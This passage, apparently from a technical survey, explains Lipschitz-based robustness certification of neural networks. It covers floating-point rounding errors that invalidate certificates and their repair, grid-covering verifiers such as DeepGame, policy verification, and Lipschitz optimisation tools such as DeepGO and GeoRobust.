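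Rounding can move an output by a fixed step no matter how close two inputs are, which is why Murray says that the floating-point execution of a network is not a Lipschitz function. Strictly speaking, float32 has finitely many numbers, so some constant would cover every pair of inputs, but it would be too large to be useful for certification.

Rounding can also cause errors in the certifier's own arithmetic. Besides the two bugs described earlier, Tobler and colleagues found that rounding could make Leino and colleagues' software compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with tiny weights. Their verified certifier therefore computes with exact fractions. When it shortens numbers to 16 decimal places to keep Gram iteration manageable, it adds a bound on the resulting error.

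Exact arithmetic reduced the number of certificates only slightly. The certifier proved 95.74% of MNIST test images robust at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified software on the same network. Attacks left 97.46% of predictions unchanged, so the true share of robust images lies between 95.74% and 97.46%. After computing the constants once, the certifier needs about 8 milliseconds per image, but computing them for a CIFAR-10 network takes hours.

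Their proof still assumes that the network itself runs without rounding errors. Murray tested whether the slack in a Lipschitz bound would absorb these errors, using Tobler and colleagues' three networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (greyscale images of clothing).

Murray first looked for any false certificate. The search moved from a test image across the decision boundary, then closed in on the boundary from both sides. It found inputs that the certifier declared robust at some radius, although the float32 network classified another input within that radius differently. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs per network. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6, far too small to matter for images. With the coarser float16 format, they rose to between 4 × 10^−4 and 9 × 10^−3.

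An attack on every certified test image found no false certificates at the radii normally used for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141). Murray attributes this to rounding errors being tiny compared with the slack in most certificates. The attack may have missed some false certificates, and the certifier never checks the size of the rounding errors, which depends on the weights.

Someone who controls the weights can therefore make the errors large. Murray added a bias of 1,000,000 to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. In float32, neighbouring numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes fine detail that the subtraction cannot recover. The gap between the computed and exact scores grew about a millionfold, but accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

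Biases do not affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier's constants stayed the same, and it still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of them. The same method with larger biases produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10 (2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images). These counts are minimums, because the search may have missed some. Tobler and colleagues had formally proved their code correct only for networks without biases, but the failure comes from the rounding, because the same constants would be valid for the biased networks in exact arithmetic.

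### A separate allowance for rounding

To fix these certificates, Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate bound on how far the computed scores can differ from the exact ones. A larger Lipschitz constant would not work, because rounding errors do not shrink as two inputs approach each other.

Let m(x) be the exact gap between the predicted class and one rival, and m̂(x) the gap that the computer obtains. Let L be a Lipschitz bound for the exact gap. Let E_x bound the rounding error in the gap at x itself, and let E_ball bound it at every input within ε of x. For any such input x′:

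1. m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball, by the rounding bound at x′.
2. m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Lε, by the Lipschitz condition, which applies because both gaps are exact.
3. m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E_x, by the rounding bound at x.

These steps guarantee that the computed prediction cannot change if m̂(x) > Lε + E_x + E_ball for every rival. Suppose the computed gap is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3. The ordinary check passes because 2 is greater than Lε = 1.5. The new check also passes if the two rounding bounds add up to 0.4, but fails if they add up to 0.6.

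The certifier computes the rounding bounds layer by layer, from input to output. At each layer, it multiplies the error from the previous layer by roughly the spectral norm, then adds the new rounding error, which grows with the magnitude of the layer's inputs. It also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

The extra allowance means fewer certificates. Murray measured the cost on six networks, including one for HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, and two for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

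| Network | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its certified accuracy, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, loses less than one point. CIFAR-10 loses more because its images have more pixel values and so a greater Euclidean length, which increases the rounding bound, and because the radius to certify is smaller. On average, the rounding allowance for CIFAR-10 was slightly larger than the Lipschitz term Lε. For the EMNIST network, it was only 8% of that term.

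The last column shows how much of the loss Murray recovered by also running each network in float64, a format with about 16 significant digits. The difference between the two runs measures most of the actual float32 error at x, and the float64 run's error bound is tiny. The float64 run also shows the actual size of the numbers inside the network, which tightens the bound for the surrounding inputs. On CIFAR-10, this recovered just over half of the lost accuracy.

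The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. On the networks with the huge biases, it certified nothing at the standard radii. It also certified nothing in float16, but in float64 the rounding allowance eliminated no certificates. Murray moved the slowest part of Gram iteration from exact fractions to float64, with a proven bound on the error. This cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from tens of hours to about 20 seconds.

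ERAN, a verifier that can account for rounding, tracks ranges of possible values through the network instead of using a global constant. On CIFAR-10, it certified 41.26% when rounding was ignored, more than Murray's 35.95%. With rounding included, ERAN certified only 3.00%, while Murray's best version certified 27.52%. The comparison favoured ERAN, because Murray undercounted its rounding errors and gave it a smaller region of inputs to certify.

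Even in Murray's approach, a proof assistant has checked only the theorems. The certifier is still an unverified Python program for fully connected ReLU networks.

The rounding model must also match the software that runs the network. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 values with zero, which the main theorem does not allow for. A larger error allowance covers that case, but the theory still does not cover hardware-specific shortcuts or operations that combine several steps.

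## How a Lipschitz bound reduces verification to a finite grid of inputs

The margin certificate evaluates the network at one input and certifies a ball around it, but the ball is often small. If a certifier also certifies balls around many nearby inputs and those balls fill a region, the prediction cannot change anywhere in that region. Wu and colleagues built a tool called DeepGame on this idea. It searches a grid of inputs around the original image for adversarial examples and uses Lipschitz constants to limit how much the network's output can change between grid points.

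### From a region to a grid

Let x be an input with n entries, R the search radius and t the grid spacing. A grid point is an input that differs from x in each entry by an integer multiple of t. The grid divides the space into cubes of side t, called cells, with grid points at their corners.

Every input is close to some grid point, which we can find by rounding each entry to the nearest grid value. No entry moves by more than t/2, so the lp distance to that grid point is at most D/2, where

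D = (n · t^p)^(1/p)

is the length of a cell's diagonal in the chosen norm. It equals nt in l1, √n · t in l2 and t in l-infinity. Balls of radius D/2 around all the grid points therefore leave no gaps. For two inputs and t = 0.1, the Euclidean diagonal is 0.141, so balls of radius 0.071 are enough.

Wu and colleagues keep only the grid points within R of x, which can leave a thin shell uncovered. On a line with t = 0.1 and R = 0.28, the last grid point is at 0.2 and its ball ends at 0.25. Including grid points out to R + D/2 covers this shell.

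Next, each grid point has to vouch for its ball. Wu and colleagues use the certificate with a separate Lipschitz constant K_c for each class c. For a grid point g with predicted class y and margin m(g), their margin condition is

D/2 ≤ m(g) / (the largest K_y + K_c over all rivals c).

The right-hand side is the certified radius at g, so the certified ball at each grid point must be at least as large as the ball needed for the cover. If the two radii are equal, the classes may tie at the edge of the ball.

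### The grid theorem

Call the distance from x to the nearest adversarial grid point the grid answer. Wu and colleagues prove that if the margin condition holds at every grid point, then

grid answer − D/2 ≤ true radius ≤ grid answer.

The upper bound needs no Lipschitz constant, because every adversarial grid point is an adversarial example. The lower bound takes four steps:

1. Let z be the nearest adversarial example, so ‖z − x‖ is the true radius.
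2. Some grid point g lies within D/2 of z, because the balls leave no gaps.
3. By the margin condition, the network gives g and z the same class, ties aside. Since z is adversarial, g is too.
4. The grid answer is therefore at most ‖g − x‖ ≤ ‖g − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ D/2 + true radius.

Subtracting D/2 from both sides gives the lower bound. In the example with two inputs and t = 0.1, if the nearest adversarial grid point is 0.5 away, the true radius is between 0.43 and 0.5. If the grid contains no adversarial point, then by step 3 the region contains no adversarial examples.

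### Counting the grid points

Suppose each input entry lies between 0 and 1, the smallest margin at any grid point is 0.5, and the two class constants add up to 10. In the l-infinity norm, D equals t, so the condition becomes t/2 ≤ 0.5/10, and the spacing can be at most 0.1. Ten balls of width 0.1 fit along each axis, so the grid has about 10^n points, or 100 million for eight inputs and 10^784 for an MNIST image.

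If a Lipschitz bound is k times too large, the grid spacing must shrink by a factor of k, which multiplies the number of points by k^n, where n is the input dimension. For a bound twice as large as necessary, this factor is 256 with eight input dimensions and about 10^236 with MNIST's 784.

The grid spacing is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, and the number of grid points grows as the n-th power of the constant. Wu and colleagues incorrectly write that the number of points is inversely proportional to the constant, but their complexity theorem has the right form, with a running time polynomial in R/t and exponential in n.

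The grid has to be finer in the Euclidean norm. With the same margin and constants, now measured in l2, the condition for MNIST is 28t ≤ 0.1, so t is at most 0.0036. This is smaller than the gap of 0.0039 between neighbouring brightness levels in a digital image. The grid would therefore have more points than there are possible images, and checking every image would take less computation.

A better approximation inside each ball reduces the number of balls needed, but that number is still exponential in n. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) covers an lp ball with smaller balls and approximates a smooth function by a tangent plane in each. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, the plane is off by at most βr²/2 at distance r from the centre of the small ball. A constant approximation, equal to the function's value at the centre, can be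 off by up to Lr. To keep the error within 0.05 with L = β = 10, the constant allows r = 0.005 and the tangent plane allows r = 0.1, which makes the balls 20 times wider. The method needs a gradient that changes gradually, which excludes ReLU networks.

### Why the margin condition usually fails

The margin condition must hold at every grid point in the region, including those near the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero. Refining the grid does not help in general, because a finer grid also has points closer to the boundary.

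Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1 and two classes. The gap between the scores is 1 − 2x, and each class constant is 1, so the boundary is at 0.5 and the margin condition simplifies to t ≤ m(g). If the grid starts at 0, the results are:

| Spacing t | Grid point nearest the boundary | Margin there | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | fails |
| 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 | just holds |
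| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | fails |
| 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.02 | fails |

The spacing of 0.2 works only because the boundary happens to lie exactly halfway between two grid points.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Suppose the region contains an adversarial example. The straight line from x to that example crosses the decision boundary at some point z, where the margin is zero, and some grid point g lies within D/2 of z. The margin falls from m(g) to zero between g and z, so m(g) is at most D/2 times the largest sum of class constants. The margin condition requires m(g) to be at least that much, so the two must be equal. This happens only if z lies exactly on the edge of the ball around g and the margin shrinks at the greatest possible rate all the way from g to z.

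Apart from such exact ties, the margin condition therefore fails whenever the region contains an adversarial example. The theorem was meant to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but when its condition holds, it normally shows only that the region is safe.

The proof of the lower bound needs slightly less than the margin condition. Step 3 requires only that the ball around each grid point with the original class contain no adversarial examples, so grid points that are themselves adversarial may have any margin. This weaker condition rarely helps, because a boundary that slants across a fine grid will eventually pass just beyond a grid point with the original class, and that point's ball will then contain adversarial examples.

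*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presented an earlier version of the method, which derived the grid spacing from a "minimum confidence gap", the smallest difference in the original class's score between any two inputs with different predictions. If the scores are continuous and the network has a decision boundary, two such inputs can be arbitrarily close together, so the gap is zero and no positive spacing is small enough. The paper suggested estimating the gap from training and test images. That estimate would be positive, but checking a grid with a spacing based on it would not prove robustness.

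### What the covering argument proves

If a region is covered by certified balls around grid points that the network assigns the same class as x, it contains no adversarial example for x. The balls may have different sizes, and grid points elsewhere don't matter. The radius of the largest ball around x that the certified balls cover is a lower bound on the true robust radius.

Wicker and colleagues also describe a procedure that fits this statement. It refines the grid until either some grid point is adversarial or the Lipschitz bound certifies the ball around every grid point. With correct constants and a complete cover, one of the two eventually happens, unless the region contains a tie between classes but no change of prediction, in which case the refinement could go on forever.

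Covering a region with evaluation points can compensate for a loose Lipschitz bound. With a margin of 0.5 and class constants that add up to 10, a single evaluation certifies a radius of 0.05. If the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere in the unit box, 10^n evaluations certify the entire box with the same constants. In principle, enough evaluations can bring the certified radius arbitrarily close to the true radius with any valid constant, however loose. Wu and colleagues accordingly present DeepGame as able to converge without a tight constant. A looser constant requires more evaluations, but adaptive methods reduce the number by placing more points where the margin is small.

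The test points can also be random. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) applies the covering argument to world models, which are programs that predict how an environment will respond to an action. Suppose the environment and the model are both L-Lipschitz, the model's error is at most ε in every tested situation, and every situation in a region lies within ρ of a tested one. The true outcome and the prediction in any situation in the region each differ by at most Lρ from their values at the nearest tested situation, so the model's error is at most ε + 2Lρ throughout the region.

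Random tests cover the region only with some probability. If the region consists of 100 equally likely cells, 917 independent tests bring the chance of missing at least one cell below 1%. That is about nine times the 100 tests needed when one is placed in each cell. The certificate also does not apply at a wall, where motion stops abruptly and the environment is not Lipschitz.

### Searching the grid as a game

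DeepGame cannot check every point of an MNIST grid, so it searches for the nearest adversarial point. It first divides the pixels into groups called features, for example by how strongly they affect the prediction. Wu and colleagues describe the search as a game in which one player chooses a feature and the other raises or lowers one of its entries by t. The game ends when the image becomes adversarial or moves farther than R from the original.

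To find the true radius, both players cooperate to reach the nearest adversarial image, so the game amounts to a shortest-path search. Wu and colleagues prove that optimal play gives exactly the radius found by searching the grid. A competitive version measures how robust individual features are by having the first player pick the features that are hardest to attack.

Wu and colleagues estimate that the game tree has roughly 1000^20 nodes for small images like those in MNIST and 50000^100 for ImageNet images, so they compute upper and lower bounds on the grid answer instead of finding it exactly. For the upper bound they use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays random games and concentrates on the moves that have worked best so far.

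The lower bound comes from A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. At each step, it explores the image with the smallest sum of its distance from the original and an estimate of the distance remaining. The estimate is the certified radius at that image, which never exceeds the true remaining distance. Once the search has ruled out all grid points up to some distance, the grid answer must be larger than that distance. A looser Lipschitz constant shrinks the estimates toward zero, so the search has to explore more images. Extending the bound from grid points to all inputs requires subtracting D/2, which for MNIST in the Euclidean norm is 14 times the spacing.

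For one MNIST image of a 4, Wu and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.012 and an upper bound of 2.84 on the true Euclidean radius. The upper bound is about 237 times the lower bound. Changing a single pixel by about three brightness levels out of 255 is enough to reach the lower bound, while reaching the upper bound takes a change about as large as turning eight pixels from black to white.

Loose constants may account for part of this gap, but so may the unfinished search, and the result does not show how much each contributed. Each A* iteration took minutes at first and could take hours as the tree grew. With more time, the search might have found a closer adversarial image or raised the lower bound further. In another test on the same image, Wu and colleagues fixed the number of iterations and varied the number of features the search could change from two to ten. The gap widened as that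 number grew.

The search was better at finding adversarial examples than at ruling them out. In a comparison with a ten-minute limit per image, DeepGame changed an average of 6.11 pixels to switch the prediction on MNIST and 2.86 on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.07 and 3.52 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. For this comparison, Wu and colleagues inflated the A* estimates, which sped up the search but lost the lower bound. The grid theorem also does not cover these pixel counts, because the number of changed pixels is not one of the lp norms it applies to.

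*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists DeepGame among the methods whose upper and lower bounds converge, rather than those that compute only one. It also describes an earlier tool, DLV, that searched a finite set of changes layer by layer. According to the survey, the later work showed that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee that the changes are small enough.

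The grid method has the advantage of needing only the network's outputs and a valid Lipschitz constant. The number of grid points does not depend directly on the number of units in the network, whereas constraint solvers of the time could handle only a few hundred ReLU units. But the number of input dimensions limits the grid method, and a search that converges in theory may not get far enough in practice.

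### Extension to video

Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, applied the same reduction to a network that recognises actions in short clips. They placed the grid on the optical flow instead of the pixel values. Optical flow describes how each pixel appears to move from one frame to the next. The theorem has the same form as before, but uses distances between flows in place of distances between images.

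For a clip of a hammer throw, the upper bound was 5,670.31 after 20 iterations and the lower bound was 52.95 after 1,000 iterations of A*. For a clip of floor gymnastics, the bounds were 2,100.45 and 146.61. Because these bounds are Euclidean distances between flows, only the ratios of upper to lower bound can be compared with the MNIST results. The ratio was about 107 for the hammer throw and 14 for the gymnastics, compared with 237 for MNIST.

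The proof has a gap because the Lipschitz condition limits how fast the scores change with the video, while the grid spacing is measured in the flow. Wu and Kwiatkowska note that the relation between video and flow depends on how the software extracts the flow, but they do not pursue it. In their experiments, brightening a frame hardly affected its flow, so two videos can have nearly the same flow and quite different pixel values. Completing the proof would require a bound on how much the video can change when the flow changes by half a cell diagonal.

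They also tested a much narrower change, brightening every pixel in a frame by the same amount. This takes only one number per frame, so there are far fewer combinations to search. After ten iterations, they reported that no brightness increase with a Euclidean size below 548.68 would change the prediction for the hammer-throw clip. This bound does not cover other kinds of changes of the same size.

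### Policy verification

The grid method is more practical when the network has only a few inputs, as many controllers do. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) study policies, which are neural networks that steer systems subject to random disturbances. One such system is a pendulum, whose state might consist of an angle and a speed. The goal is to prove that, with probability at least ρ, the system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state.

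Their proof uses a second neural network, V, that assigns a positive number to each state. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- V decreases on average at each step, until the system reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − ρ).

If a quantity starts at or below 1 and falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/(1 − ρ) is at most 1 − ρ. For ρ = 0.9999, V would have to reach 10,000 for the system to enter an unsafe state, so the probability of entering one is at most 0.0001.

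There are infinitely many states, so the verifier divides them into cells and checks the centre of each one. For the third condition, it requires the average next value of V from the centre to be less than the lowest value of V in the cell, minus τL. Here τ is the largest l1 distance from the centre to any point in the cell, and L limits how fast the next value can change with the state:

L = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1),

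where L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of V, the system and the policy. If the state moves by a small distance, the policy's action moves by up to L_π times as much, so the state and the action together move by up to L_π + 1 times as much. The system and V can then magnify the change further.

A small example from Badings and colleagues shows how loose the usual bound can be. Their network has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

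ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Multiplying the layers' l1 constants gives a Lipschitz bound of 5 × 2 = 10. Weighting the units lowers the bound to 6, and then treating ReLU more carefully lowers it to 4. The bound of 4 is exact because the output changes four times as fast as x₁ when only the first unit is active.

Suppose that V and the policy both have a Lipschitz constant of 4, that the verifier uses an upper bound of 10 for both, and that L_f is 1. Then L is 10 × 11 = 110 instead of 4 × 5 = 20. With the same slack in the check, the cells must be 5.5 times narrower, so the verifier needs about 30 times as many cells for two state variables, 166 times as many for three and 915 times as many for four.

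Badings and colleagues also replace V by its logarithm. For ρ = 0.9999, V has to rise from at most 1 on the starting states to at least 10,000 on the unsafe ones, so even its exact Lipschitz constant is large. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 9.2. In one example, this allows cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension, which cuts the number of cells by a factor of at least 3,600 for two state variables.

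Their experiments tested the two improvements separately and together. The table gives the average time in seconds to find and verify a certificate for the pendulum. A dash means that at least three of ten runs did not finish within 30 minutes:

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 721 | – | – |
| Tighter Lipschitz bounds only | 108 | 191 | – |
| Logarithm only | 226 | 229 | 218 |
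| Both | 77 | 71 | 137 |

Tighter bounds alone made the procedure almost seven times faster at ρ = 0.8, but at ρ = 0.999999 they were not enough without the logarithm. On the easiest benchmark, they made little difference once the logarithm was in place, cutting the time from 54 seconds to 47 at ρ = 0.8. These times don't measure the grid check alone, because they include training V and adjusting the policy whenever the verifier finds a violation. The verifier refines only the cells where a check fails and smaller cells might help.

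The number of state variables remained the main limit. With both improvements, the method verified systems with three state variables in under ten minutes on average, although it failed on one of them at ρ = 0.999999. With four state variables, it reached ρ = 0.9999 within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

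## Adaptive search with a Lipschitz bound

A uniform grid uses the same spacing everywhere, even where the margin is large enough for a few evaluations to suffice. Lipschitz optimisation instead uses earlier results to choose each new evaluation point, concentrating on places where the function could still be lowest. Piyavskii and Shubert each published the one-dimensional method in 1972. In 2018, Ruan and colleagues built the neural network verifier DeepGO on it.

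### The sawtooth bound

Suppose only one input can vary, from 0 to 1. As before, g(t) is the original class's score minus the highest rival score, but t is now the value of that input. The prediction cannot change if g stays positive.

Let K be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of g. If we evaluate g at a point y, then g(t) ≥ g(y) − K|t − y| for every t. The graph of this lower bound is an upside-down V with its peak at the measured value. Taking the highest of these bounds at each t gives a sawtooth curve that touches g at every evaluated point and never rises above it. Between two neighbouring points y₁ < y₂, the lowest point of the curve is at

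t = (y₁ + y₂)/2 + (g(y₁) − g(y₂))/(2K),

and its height is

(g(y₁) + g(y₂))/2 − K(y₂ − y₁)/2.

The lowest point of the sawtooth gives a lower bound on the minimum of g, and the smallest measured value gives an upper bound. The search evaluates g at that lowest point, updates both bounds and repeats until they differ by at most a chosen tolerance ε.

Here is an example with K = 2:

| Point evaluated | Value of g | Lower bound on the minimum | Upper bound |
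|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The evaluation at 0.6 replaces the tooth at −0.4 with two teeth at −0.1. The two new teeth always have the same height, halfway between the old tooth and the new measurement. The next evaluation therefore does not raise the lower bound, because it removes only one of the teeth at −0.1. Ruan and colleagues write that the lower bound rises at every step, which overlooks these ties, but the method still works. After five evaluations the lower bound is positive, so the prediction cannot change anywhere between 0 and 1. Finding the minimum to within 0.05 would require more evaluations.

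The halfway rule also shows that the search ends. Until the search stops, every measurement is more than ε above the lowest tooth, so each new tooth is more than ε/2 higher than the one it replaces. No tooth can rise above the maximum of g, so the search can make only finitely many replacements.

### What a loose constant costs

The search is slowest on a flat function. If g has the same value everywhere, a tooth between points a distance h apart is Kh/2 deep, and the search cannot stop until every tooth is at most ε deep. On a domain of length 1, it needs at least K/(2ε) intervals. With K = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 100 intervals, and with K = 20 it is 200. The search halves intervals on a flat function, so it would stop at 128 and 256. The true Lipschitz constant of a flat function is zero, so the search needs more than one interval only because K is loose.

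Adaptive search saves work where g is well above its minimum. With K = 10 and ε = 0.05, intervals can be 0.21 wide instead of 0.01 in a region where g is 1 above its minimum.

When there are several inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another. For each value of the first input it tries, it runs a complete inner search to find the minimum over the remaining inputs. If the search over each input needs 100 intervals, two inputs require about 10,000 network evaluations and eight require about 10^16. Doubling K multiplies the work for eight inputs by 256, the same factor as for a uniform grid.

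The errors of the nested searches also add up. To keep the total error within 0.05 over eight inputs, each search would need a tolerance of about 0.006, which raises the worst case from 100 intervals per input to 800. Ruan and colleagues describe a version that considers all unfinished inner searches together and continues the most promising one. This can reduce the work, but the worst case remains exponential in the number of inputs.

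### DeepGO's experiments

Like the grid method, DeepGO needs only the network's outputs. The number of runs depends on K, ε and the number of inputs that can change. Network size mainly affects how long each run takes, but it can also indirectly affect the number of runs, because a deeper network may have a larger Lipschitz constant or one that is harder to bound.

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with two solver-based tools, SHERLOCK and Reluplex, on networks with two inputs and one output. Each tool had to find the range of the output to within 0.01 when both inputs could vary from 0 to 10:

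| Hidden layers | Units | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO took less time on the network with 1,000 units than on either network with 500. Its times are only roughly comparable with those of the other tools, because Ruan and colleagues took the other tools' times from the SHERLOCK paper, whose experiments ran on a more powerful computer, and trained their own networks on that paper's data. The networks also had two inputs, which is close to the best case for DeepGO.

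The MNIST experiments used seven networks with 5 to 19 layers and images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. DeepGO could change only eight of the 196 pixels, but each could take any value from 0 to 1. For one image of a 0, the network's confidence in the correct answer was 99.95%, and DeepGO computed a range of 74.36% to 99.98% over all values of the eight pixels. The confidences sum to 100%, so no other digit could exceed 25.64%, and the prediction could not change. Even if the true minimum were lower by the full tolerance of 5 percentage points, at 69.36%, the prediction would still be 0.

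For another region, on an image of a 9, the same method found that one network's confidence could fall to 1.8%, with the network classifying the image as an 8. A second network's confidence never fell below 94.2% on the same region. None of the seven networks was safe on every image and region tested.

A search over eight pixels is feasible only when K is small. With ε = 0.05 and K = 0.5, a flat function needs five intervals per pixel, or about 390,000 combinations. With K = 10, it needs 10^16. A proven upper bound can easily be too large for this search, so it is very tempting to use a smaller number that is probably large enough.

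### When the search estimates its own constant

DeepGO can estimate K as it runs by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points by a safety factor η greater than 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this preserves convergence because, as the points fill the interval, the steepest measured slope approaches the best Lipschitz constant, so η times that slope eventually exceeds it.

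The search may stop long before then. Suppose g(t) = 1 − 0.1t, except for a narrow spike near t = 0.3 where g drops to −1 and the prediction changes. The search evaluates g(0) = 1 and g(1) = 0.9, which gives a slope of magnitude 0.1. With η = 1.5, it sets K to 0.15. The lowest tooth is then at 0.875, only 0.025 below the smallest measurement. With ε = 0.05, the search stops after two evaluations and reports a positive minimum.

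A smaller tolerance does not help here. If the search continued, it would evaluate g near t = 0.83 and t = 0.69, and the teeth to the left of these points would then lie above 0.9, the value already measured at t = 1. The search would therefore never return to that part of the interval. Its points would collect near t = 1, the estimate of K would stay at 0.15, and the search would never find the spike. The limit argument assumes dense sampling, which only a correct K guarantees.

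If K is proven, the search guarantees that both bounds are correct whenever it stops. If K is estimated, the lower bound is correct only if the estimate is large enough, and the search does not check this. The upper bound is still valid because it is an actual output of the network, so any adversarial example the search finds is real. As a proof of robustness, however, the result has the same weakness as a CLEVER score.

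*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and to networks that mix several types of layer. Its tool, DeepAgn, is widely applicable because it needs only the network's outputs. It uses the same rule for K, so K is still an estimate.

In the paper's own tests, DeepAgn reported a false safe radius when K was fixed at 0.1. It found the correct radius when K was 1 or more, but needed more iterations as K increased. A user who did not already know the correct radius could not have told which values of K were safe. The running time also grew exponentially with the number of pixels that could change.

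On one type of recurrent MNIST network, DeepAgn's average radius was 0.52, compared with 0.02 for POPQORN, a tool that computes proven bounds, and 0.84 for an attack. The attack result is consistent with a true radius of 0.52 but does not confirm it. In an audio test, the paper gives 0.1591 as the exact maximum safe radius of a clip but also describes the network as safe at 0.2. If both figures refer to the same clip and measure, as they appear to, one of them is wrong.

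### Searching without a constant

DIRECT, an optimisation method from 1993, also avoids choosing K. It divides the search space into boxes, evaluates the function at their centres, and splits the boxes that could contain the minimum for some positive K. It always splits one of the largest boxes, so the boxes eventually shrink everywhere. DIRECT would therefore find the spike in the earlier example if it ran for long enough.

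*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted DIRECT to search for the combination of rotation, shift and scaling that most reduces the margin. The paper's tool, GeoRobust, searches one dimension per transformation parameter, regardless of how many pixels the image has. For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, the average time rose only from 2.4 seconds with one parameter to 4.5 seconds with four.

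After T iterations over n parameters, the error is provably less than K · (T + 1)^(−1/n). With K = 10, this bound guarantees an error below 0.05 after about 200 iterations for one parameter and 1.6 billion for four. Using the bound to decide when to stop also requires a value for K.

GeoRobust declares an image verified when its estimated lower bound on the margin is positive. It computes this bound by applying the steepest slope it has measured to the box with the lowest centre value. The estimate can therefore fail if that slope is too small or if the worst transformation lies in another box. In tests on ResNet50 with all three transformations, GeoRobust verified 46% of images, the same share for which a grid search found no misclassification. This agreement suggests that GeoRobust is good at finding transformations that cause misclassification, but both methods could miss one that lies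 between their test points.

Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, are more explicit about this risk. Their tool, H²V, runs a single curve through the whole parameter space, which turns a search over several parameters into a search along one line. Points that are close in the space can be far apart on the curve, and the two distances are related by a power. The method therefore bounds the change in output by a Hölder constant times a power of the distance along the curve.

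H²V estimates this constant as it runs. Its developers state that a result could in theory be incorrect, and they give conditions under which the method is provably sound. They found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmarks, which is useful evidence about how often the estimate works but doesn't prove that it always does. They also ran the tool on video networks and on ImageNet networks as large as ResNet152.

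### Rotations and scalings with a proven constant

Geometric transformations also allow a fully proven version of the search. A rotation has one parameter, the angle, and a known formula turns the angle into pixel values. To find a pixel of the rotated image, software traces its position back to the original image and averages the nearby pixels. The slope of this calculation is much easier to bound than that of a whole network.

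In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a tool called DeepG that uses this fact. For each pixel and each range of angles, it works as follows:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fits a straight line that lies on or below all of these values.
2. It computes an upper bound L on how fast the difference between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
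3. It uses Lipschitz optimisation to bound how far the value can drop below the line between samples, and lowers the line by that amount.

A similar calculation gives a line above the pixel's value. A separate network verifier then checks all images whose pixels stay between their two lines. The Lipschitz search handles only the transformation, so the amount of computation it needs does not depend on the network. But the lines also allow images that no rotation produces, and the verifier may fail because of them.

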